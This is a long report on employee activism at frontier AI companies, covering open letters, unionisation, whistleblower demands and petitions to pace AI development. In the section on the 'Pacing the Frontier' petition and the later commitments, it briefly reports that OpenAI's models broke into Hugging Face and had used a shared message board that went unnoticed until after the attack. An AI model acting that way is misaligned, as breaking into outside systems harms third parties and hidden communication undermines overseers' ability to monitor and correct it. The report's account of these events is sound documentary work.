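Altman's supporters can reply that the staff protected the mission from a board that was about to wreck it. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. If most of the staff had moved, they would have continued the same research at Microsoft, a listed company with no nonprofit in charge. WilmerHale also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, so employees were not overriding a decision that a particular model was too dangerous.

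The second reading explains well why reasonable people signed, but the problem raised by the first remains. A board that wants to stop a dangerous launch may again have evidence it can't share and face staff who stand to gain from going ahead. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the formal power to delay a release, but its members may hesitate to use it, knowing that most of the directors who fired Altman in 2023 lost their board seats.

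### "We Will Not Be Divided", February 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed AI companies to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk", which would push defence contractors to stop using its products. Officials also raised the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to fill its orders. Meanwhile the Pentagon was negotiating with Google and OpenAI, and xAI had already agreed to its terms.

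Google and OpenAI employees feared that officials were playing the companies off against each other. In an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", they asked their leaders to stand together and keep refusing the two uses that Anthropic had refused. They argued that this tactic would work only while staff at each company did not know where the others stood, and that a joint letter could fix this. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the organisers did not work at either company and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. The organisers checked that signatories were employees and let them sign anonymously, as about half did.

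The open letter from Google and OpenAI employees gained signatures quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported more than 200 on 27 February, and Lee (2026) gave an early count of 176 from Google and 47 from OpenAI. On 28 February the letter had 573 signatures from Google and 93 from OpenAI, according to *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). By 10 March, Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900. The highest published figure is "nearly a thousand", in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, so the final count was probably between 900 and 1,000.

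The signers were a small part of both workforces. Google had about 187,000 employees in mid-2025, according to Lee, so its 573 signers were about 0.3% of staff. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, so its 93 signers were about 2%. Google's share would be higher among employees who work on AI. Even so, the protest was much smaller than the one over Maven, which drew about 4,000 signatures when Google had fewer employees.

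The letter was an appeal, without a threat like the one OpenAI's staff had made in 2023. More than 100 Google employees working on AI were more direct about what the company should do in a second letter, addressed to chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had already expressed support for Anthropic's position. The Decoder reported that they asked Google to forbid the use of its Gemini models to watch American citizens or to run autonomous weapons without human oversight.

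#### What OpenAI signed

On 27 February Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. He also told CNBC that he did not think the Pentagon should threaten AI companies with the Defense Production Act. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work.

The contract language that OpenAI first published allowed the Pentagon to use the models for all lawful purposes. The models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The limits on surveillance also referred to existing law. OpenAI said it had further protection because it would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its safety controls in place and involve its own security-cleared staff.

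Anthropic had wanted its two limits to apply regardless of what the law allowed. A promise to follow the law still allows much of what the signatories feared. The Pentagon writes its own policy on autonomous weapons and can change it, and US agencies can buy some personal data about Americans, such as location records, from commercial brokers without a warrant. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", according to Fortune.

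Within days Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it had looked opportunistic. In early March the company and the Pentagon added a clause to the contract against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using commercially bought data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use its models under the contract unless it was amended again. The amendment left the wording on autonomous weapons essentially unchanged.

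The signatories could count the surveillance clause as a partial success, although it is unclear how much they influenced it. Outside lawyers had criticised the first text, and many customers had deleted ChatGPT in protest. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the agreement in March and said surveillance and lethal autonomy had both deserved more deliberation.

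Anthropic sued on 9 March after the Pentagon carried out its threat to designate the company a supply chain risk. More than 30 Google and OpenAI employees, including Dean, supported Anthropic in an amicus brief, a document in which outsiders to a case give the judge their views. Fortune noted that they signed in a personal capacity and called the filing an unusual show of solidarity between rivals. Later that month Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures. But Anthropic did not get its military business back, and in September the Pentagon said it had stopped using the company's products, including in the Maven Smart System.

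#### What Google signed

Google's negotiations took longer, which gave its staff a second chance. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that hundreds of them asked Pichai on 27 April to refuse all classified military work. ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported more than 560 signatures, more than 20 of them from directors, vice presidents and senior researchers. The total later passed 600.

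This demand was broader than the one in February. The signatories made it because classified systems often run on networks with no connection to the outside world, where Google has little means of checking what anyone does with Gemini. They warned that the military could use the model for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons without their knowledge.

Google signed anyway. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) reported that within about a week the Pentagon had announced agreements with Google and six other companies to put their AI on classified networks. Google's terms allow "any lawful purpose", the same broad wording that Anthropic had rejected. Google has said that its agreements include conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that departing researchers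 consider those conditions weaker in practice than Google claims, and that Google has limited visibility into how the military uses its models and no clear veto over that use.

Several people left over the agreement. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned in June and wrote that senior management had insisted Google would not sign it. If his account is right, some staff had less reason to campaign before Google signed, because their managers had told them it wouldn't. René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, also resigned in June. Paul reported in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* that Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, both at DeepMind, resigned in October.

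Google replied that it follows a consistent process for reviewing public-sector contracts, including a check against its AI Principles, and that it protects staff who raise concerns. The principles ruled out weapons until February 2025, so the check is now less strict than it was before then. No later report suggests that Google has changed the agreement.

### Union organising at Google DeepMind

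Some DeepMind employees in London had already concluded that letters were too weak and turned to a union, which could use a legal process that Google could not simply ignore. In 2024, about 200 employees had signed a letter against military contracts, roughly 5% of the lab's staff according to TIME. Google's removal of its weapons pledge the next year gave staff a new grievance, and by April 2025 about 300 were trying to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU), according to the Financial Times.

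On 5 May 2026 the CWU and a larger union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. They announced the request days after the Pentagon agreement. The organisers want the US and Israeli militaries to stop using Google's AI, and they want Google to restore the 2018 pledge. They also ask for an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Mint, the wider campaign has included threats of "research strikes", in which employees would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

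The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) reports that 98% of its DeepMind members voted to seek recognition, but Google told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise. Both statements can be true, since the union balloted only its own members, not the 1,000 or so people it hoped to represent. The union did not say how many members took part, so the 98% is weak evidence of what the rest of the office wanted.

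Google rejected the request on 19 May but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. This opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which both sides could extend (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). If talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body that can require an employer to recognise them. A new employment law had made that process easier for unions a month before Google's decision.

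The two unions had used this route before, in an application over Google UK that is the subject of the Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025). In May 2026, Google still had no recognised union in its British business.

As of 1 December 2026, DeepMind staff were still waiting to vote on union recognition. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that a ballot of about 1,200 employees was coming soon, but gave no date. The unions need more votes for recognition than against it, and the organisers hope that over half the office will vote. Steinhorn's newsletter is sympathetic to the union, and she spoke to two anonymous current employees and to Liguori, who was active in the campaign before she left.

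Winning the ballot would not give the union a say over the Pentagon contract. The request for recognition covers bargaining on pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. Google has taken the same position with staff, according to Steinhorn. The company could agree to discuss more but has no obvious reason to do so.

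The right to refuse a project may be the organisers' most realistic demand. It concerns what an individual employee has to do at work, which is closer to a union's usual concerns than a ban on selling to an army. It would also be a smaller concession for Google, since the company could give the project to someone else. The employee would avoid work they morally object to, and the contract would continue unless so many specialists refused that the work stalled, as happened with the air gap in 2018.

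The organisers' main strength may be that they are hard to replace. They told Steinhorn that DeepMind worries about losing researchers and has made no layoffs in years. Liguori argued that AI companies could not withstand a strike because their systems need constant maintenance, though she did not claim that one was close. Employees still at DeepMind think bad publicity may also have changed how managers treat the organisers. DeepMind is considering changes to the lifelong non-disparagement clauses in its contracts, which forbid staff to criticise the company, after Liguori made hers public.

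Kelly (2026) reported in November, in *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*, that Google had agreed to let another union, Prospect, speak to its staff across the UK about the benefits of joining. An access agreement lets a union recruit, but it doesn't oblige Google to bargain.

### Should employees have a say over military use?

The most common objection to these campaigns is that elected governments should decide how their armed forces use technology. Altman made a version of it in March 2026 when, according to Fortune, he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power, apparently referring to Amodei. The objection applies even more strongly to employees. Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the Pentagon, but Google's engineers are unelected. The employees who signed in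 February were also a small minority at their companies. Other engineers could use the same methods to block a mission that the signatories would support.

The employees who backed Anthropic in court answered that the law has not caught up, and that until it does, the limits developers write into contracts and build into their products are an important safeguard against catastrophic misuse. An official who buys AI software may not know how often it fails. The Google staff who wrote to Pichai in April said that, as people who work on AI, they know these systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes.

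Refusing to sell something is also much less than a veto over national defence. The Pentagon kept Maven after Google left, and by May 2026 it could turn to seven other AI companies instead of Anthropic. The democratic argument supports the government's freedom to choose another supplier more than it supports punishing a company for refusing, which Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing.

The reply is weaker where staff want a company to sell its models and then police how an elected government uses them. An engineer in London or California is badly placed to judge a classified operation, and few voters would want a supplier to be able to switch off a system in the middle of one. This may be why the April letter asked Google to refuse all classified work. Refusing would avoid the problem, but Google would also give up any influence over how the military uses AI.

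Both sides in this dispute rely on rules that are easy to change. Google deleted its pledge in 2025, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on autonomous weapons. A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be harder to undo, would bind every supplier, and would be written by elected legislators.

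## Staff campaigns for laws and outside oversight

### A Right to Warn, June 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and that unusual corporate structures would not change this. Until governments supervised the companies effectively, they wrote, staff would be among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented staff from raising concerns with anyone except their employer. Whistleblower law was little help, they said, because it focused on illegal acts, and many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

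Eleven of the 13 came from OpenAI, TIME reported, and six signed anonymously. All four who still worked at OpenAI were among the six. The only current employee of either company to give his name was Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. The group asked AI companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have already earned;
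- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff can speak publicly about risks if they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it before going public. OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", Engadget reported. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the group for offering few details. The lack of detail made the letter less persuasive, but the signatories were complaining about contracts that kept them from providing it.

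OpenAI had partly met the first request before the letter appeared. In May 2024, after press reports about its exit agreements, it told former employees that it would not enforce their non-disparagement terms. Anthropic has since promised not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind was still considering changes to its lifelong clauses in late 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic now accept anonymous reports, which meets part of the second request. But reports at OpenAI go to its Compliance team, with no direct route to the board's safety committee. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closest to the independent organisation the signatories wanted.

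Outsiders cannot easily judge whether a company has a culture of open criticism. In 2026 Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, thezvi reprinted the post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns.

No frontier developer has publicly accepted the fourth request. A company that accepted it would have to tolerate a breach of confidentiality whenever an employee could show that the company's internal process had failed, and the company and the employee would often disagree about whether it had.

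### The letter for SB 1047, September 2024

Three months later a larger group of staff campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill by the state senator Scott Wiener that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

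On 9 September 2024, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They included senior researchers such as Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Writing in a personal capacity, they said the most powerful models might soon make it easier to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought companies could feasibly test for these dangers and guard against them.

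Most of the signatories' employers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed the bill. OpenAI told Wiener that rules for frontier AI belonged in federal law and that his bill could drive companies and engineers out of California. Anthropic did not formally endorse the bill, but after obtaining many of the amendments it had asked for, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it. Signing therefore meant publicly contradicting the company's lobbyists for an OpenAI engineer, but going only slightly further than the chief executive for an Anthropic engineer.

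Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The signatories could offer him expertise but had no leverage over him, whereas OpenAI's staff had been able to put pressure on their board in 2023 by threatening to quit.

### SB 53 and the subpoenas, 2025

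After the veto, Newsom asked outside experts for advice, and they wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Wiener drew on it for SB 53, a less demanding bill that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects some employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they met certain federal or European standards.

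Staff were less visible in the campaign for SB 53, and no public employee letter matched the one for SB 1047. The best-known intervention came after the signing and concerned OpenAI's treatment of the bill's supporters. On 10 October Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a small nonprofit that had campaigned for SB 53, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had brought an OpenAI subpoena to his home. The company sought, among other things, his private messages about the bill with legislators and former OpenAI employees. It had also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticised it.

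Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly. "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career", he wrote, "this doesn't seem great." He added that OpenAI must not become a frightening power instead of a virtuous one. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk in a lawsuit against the company, which therefore had good reason to ask who was funding such groups. Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with Encode's funding. Kwon's reply explains why OpenAI would ask about funding better than why it would demand messages about SB 53.

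Achiam kept his job, and in July 2026 thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* listed him among the leading OpenAI signatories of the next big petition.

### Former employees and OpenAI's restructuring

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to accept an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was trying to stop it from removing its business from the nonprofit's control. The twelve included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and William Saunders, who had all signed *A Right to Warn*. The group said OpenAI's leaders had cited the nonprofit's control to recruit and reassure staff, and that ending that control would fundamentally violate OpenAI's mission.

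Later that month, some former employees also joined an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had to approve the restructuring. OpenAI replied that its plan would strengthen the nonprofit. It added that its new for-profit would resemble Anthropic, where it said some of the former employees now worked. According to Fortune, the group behind the letter answered that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed it worked at Anthropic.

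On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It said it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. The structure it adopted in October left the OpenAI Foundation in charge and included the safety conditions the two states had negotiated.

The former employees got much of what they wanted, but it is hard to say how much they contributed. The attorneys general had the power to block the plan, and they were also hearing from charities, academics and Musk's lawyers. Former staff could add first-hand evidence of what OpenAI had promised the people it hired. This evidence was probably more useful to officials already examining the company than the 2024 letter had been to a governor deciding on a bill.

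### Money for and against AI laws

By 2026 OpenAI's staff were also questioning their leaders' political spending. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns for lighter AI regulation. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that employees raised this with the global affairs team. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed the team's chief, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC.

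On 1 June OpenAI distanced itself from the super PAC Leading the Future in a post. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff, drawing on internal Slack messages. The staff may have won less than it seemed. OpenAI says it neither funds nor directs the super PAC, but according to Transformer, one of the group's operatives had described the company as a "corporate funder" with "a say".

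Seven employees responded by giving more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, which supports candidates who favour tighter safety rules for frontier developers (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*). That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given to the other side.

### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies published a joint petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, progress might become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to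 slow down alone.

The signatories made one request, that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools the world could use to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

#### Building the means to slow down

The signatories asked for the tools to make a later slowdown possible, not for an immediate one. These tools would take time to build. A company will agree to slow down only if it can check that its competitors are doing the same, so outsiders would need technical tools to verify how much computing power a developer is using, or what it did in a training run. The governance tools would have to specify what triggers a slowdown, who decides that it has begun, and what happens to a company that cheats.

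The petition leaves all of this open. Thezvi pointed to research from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, as a possible start. According to this work, an outsider can reproduce a model's internal calculations exactly if the developer reports enough information. An inspector might then be able to rerun a sample of them and compare the results with what the company declared. The policy researcher Tim Fist suggested starting with transparency, government expertise and better enforcement of chip export controls.

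Some reports blurred the distinction between building tools to slow AI and using them. Gold wrote in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* stressed that they had not. Peter Wildeford of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

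People with different views could therefore sign. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that companies and countries must coordinate a slowdown "to survive". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on strategic futures, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for one. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, opposed stopping and promised followers to fight a permanent pause.

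#### Who signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on launch day, with 1,134 signatures. Of these, 267 were anonymous, which is under a quarter, compared with about half for the February letter on military AI. Signing openly was presumably easier when senior managers had done the same. The list had grown to 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Jasmine Wang gave a final figure of 1,386, including herself. The number of signatures from OpenAI rose from 330 at launch to 394.

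| Company | Signatures on launch day | Share of staff (Trask's estimate) | Company's public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed the petition |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed the aim |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 1.9% | General statement about safe development |
| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Declined to comment |

Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier lab employees. The AI researcher Andrew Trask, whose figures thezvi published, calculated only about 4% for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together on the first evening. Most of the gap comes from different estimates of how many people work at these companies, and little of it from later signatures. Trask used LinkedIn, which showed 10,473 people at OpenAI, more than twice the 4,500 or so that Lee had given in February. OpenAI's 394 signatories are just under 4% of its staff by the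 larger number and almost 9% by the smaller. LinkedIn may overcount, because people can list an employer without being on its payroll, but OpenAI may also have grown since February.

Even by Wang's estimate, at least nine in ten employees did not sign. Thezvi noted that a much higher proportion of senior people did. Anthropic's signatories included Dario Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, also signed, as did Anca Dragan, who runs its safety and alignment work, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also named Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI in 2024. Thezvi's list of leading signatories included neither Sam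 Altman nor Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

#### Staff pressure or company policy?

The day after publication, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Staff petitions usually put pressure on management, so this raises the question of whether the campaign belonged to staff or management, and the answer differs from company to company.

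Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic employees who signed the petition in July were agreeing with a position their employer and chief executive already held. This may help explain why they supplied nearly half of the signatures, even though Anthropic has a smaller workforce than OpenAI or Google.

OpenAI's case is mixed. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term "pacing". Metz and Ghaffary note in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Bloomberg had reported on employees circulating the petition before its release. According to Notebookcheck, two nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, organised the petition. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode's lawyer a year earlier, so the campaign probably did not begin as a company project.

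But management took part before the petition's text was final, and OpenAI then cautiously endorsed its aim, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman already had his own reasons to act. He described the Hugging Face incident as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said on a podcast released the same day as the petition that society might need time to adapt.

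At Google and Meta, the signatories went further than their companies. Google offered a sentence about developing AI safely. The 62 signatures from Meta clearly did not represent company policy. Meta's chief scientist signed on the same day that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Zuckerberg told The New York Times that tight control of AI would mean "abandoning our values".

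Company involvement may also have affected what the petition left out. Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, called the petition decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it understated the danger. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Thezvi agreed with that version but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Without an earlier draft, outsiders cannot tell which phrases OpenAI asked for and which the organisers chose to attract more signatories.

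#### China, self-interest and other objections

The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if the American labs paced themselves. Axios reported that US companies and officials share this fear because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are catching up. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, and the signatories also oppose doing so. Ball answered that the United States and China could start with a deal between themselves. According to Nolan, some experts compare this to nuclear arms control, where each side accepts limits because it can check the other's compliance. The tools would be of limited use if China refused to join, but nobody can find out whether it would accept inspections until someone has designed them.

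Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a simpler complaint about the companies: "They could just stop." This applies much more to Amodei than to an engineer who cannot halt a training run. Amodei's defenders can answer that a company that stops alone may lose its customers and researchers to a less careful competitor, leaving the danger in place. That is only a partial defense, because companies have room to slow particular work. OpenAI paused some of its own training after the Hugging Face attack and stayed in business. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed but said he would also like the labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

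Other critics suspect the largest companies of seeking rules that would keep out smaller rivals. The Next Web called this charge unproven but said it follows every safety letter from big labs. Many of the signatories do have a financial interest, since they hold shares in the companies that dominate the market. Whether a pacing system would protect those companies depends on its design. Limiting the pace of only the few most advanced developers would mainly restrict the signatories' own employers, while requiring an expensive licence for everyone would hurt newcomers more. The request is too general to show which design would result.

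Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, titled its September statement *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026). A warning can be correct even if the person giving it would profit from the response. The signatories' motives matter more in deciding who should write the rules than in judging whether the warning is correct, and a government could use their technical knowledge without having them draft the rules.

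One reader of thezvi's newsletter doubted that the petition would work, arguing that it was addressed to the wrong people. Employees can put pressure on managers, the reader wrote, but the US government was unwilling to share control of important technology with international bodies. Another reader, who sometimes briefs policymakers, replied that public signals from credible experts make it politically safer for officials to act. The SB 1047 letter supports the first reader's view. The petition's more immediate effect was on the companies, whose leaders had now publicly committed to preparing for a slowdown.

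### Amodei's essay and the commitments that followed

More details of the Hugging Face attack became public in August. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, recounted that OpenAI had for months trained models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed only after the attack. In early September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race could safely go.

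Staff began to ask for more than the petition had. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned on 8 September, employees at several companies urged their top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place, according to a New York Times report in The Irish Times. At a staff meeting that week, Altman said OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards for the industry.

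On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that AI companies had to improve their models more slowly. Six weeks earlier he had signed a request only for the means to slow down. The essay proposed three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others.

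Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. Amodei's first step, letting in outside evaluators, has since led to written terms in Anthropic's October agreement with METR and OpenAI's November agreement with four assessors. A company can take this step even if its rivals don't.

His second step is harder. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public within a year, and investors would be paying for growth. The companies also feared that an agreement among themselves to slow down could break antitrust law, two people told The New York Times. Deals between rivals to hold back products are generally suspect under competition law, whatever the reasons for them. A government could remove much of that risk by authorising or supervising the coordination, which gives the companies a practical reason to want the help their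 staff had requested.

Staff had helped secure these commitments but had little control over whether their companies kept them. In their October letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni urged OpenAI to keep Altman's promise and said they feared it would use their dismissal as a pretext for ending its work with METR. OpenAI responded that it agreed with their recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The November agreement at least partly supports OpenAI's statement.

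### What governments have done

The US government had already shown that it could delay a model. In the two months before the petition, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Nolan said these interventions had few rules and little transparency. They affected who could use finished models in the United States and abroad, while the signatories worried about how fast companies build new ones.

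Members of Congress reacted to the petition and to the resignations that followed. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, linked the petition to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". By mid-September, Senators Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley, who rarely agree, had called for investigations and regulation. Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, wanted Congress to create an AI regulator.

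President Trump preferred voluntary arrangements. Axios reported that on 25 September, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a continuing dialogue between the two countries. Four days later, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

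The dialogue with China comes closest to the international effort the signatories wanted, and it weakens the claim that Beijing would never discuss the subject. But the two governments still have no method for checking each other's training runs. The accord might help indirectly if the auditors learn things that a future regulator could use. Neither the dialogue nor the accord lets anyone measure or limit how fast a company's models improve.

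### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

By September, some AI workers were joking that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed, according to The Irish Times. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is an attempt to build something that lasts longer than an open letter. It began as an informal side project. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on 10 September, two days after Coxon resigned. Its organisers want "stronger safeguards" and aim to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments".

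Mishkin acknowledged that people at AI companies might be wondering whether they should leave too. She asked those who remained to think about "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, she was arguing for voice over exit at a time when one exit had the whole industry's attention.

Unlike the union at Google DeepMind, the coalition can bring together people from competing companies, who can compare what their employers have promised and notice when one falls behind. But it has no counterpart to the legal process that British unions can use to make an employer recognise them. It is also unclear how many people have joined, or whether any company has agreed to deal with it. Its members will find some commitments much easier to enforce than others. They can check whether an evaluator has a desk and the right system access, but Altman said he was willing to slow down alongside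 his rivals without giving a date or speed they could measure him against.

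## Resigning in public

The organisers of the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff want people to use the leverage that comes with a job at an AI company. Someone who resigns gives up most of that leverage but may be more convincing as a result. Employees give up little by objecting internally, so a manager can't easily tell a passing doubt from a deep conviction, whereas few people would leave a well-paid job over a passing doubt.

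Resigning also lets people speak more freely because they no longer need a manager's goodwill, although confidentiality agreements usually still apply. Colleagues also learn from a public resignation that someone else shares their worry. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described how people hide opinions they expect others to reject, so that each of them underestimates how many agree. Once one person speaks openly, the next risks less by doing the same, and a group can seem to change its mind within days.

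But the company loses a critic who knew how it worked. Someone who has left can't read a test result, insist on another experiment or argue with the Safety Advisory Group, and their knowledge of the company's models soon goes out of date. Their replacement may worry less, or the company may not replace them at all.

### The founders of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left quietly at the end of 2020, as did his sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several other colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI announced that the group planned a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei said it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and that people who disagree should leave with colleagues they trust and carry out their own. He hoped that a company that did this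 well would push its competitors to copy it.

OpenAI's own founders had reasoned similarly in 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, they thought a nonprofit would be a more trustworthy place to build advanced AI than Google's laboratory, which led the field at the time.

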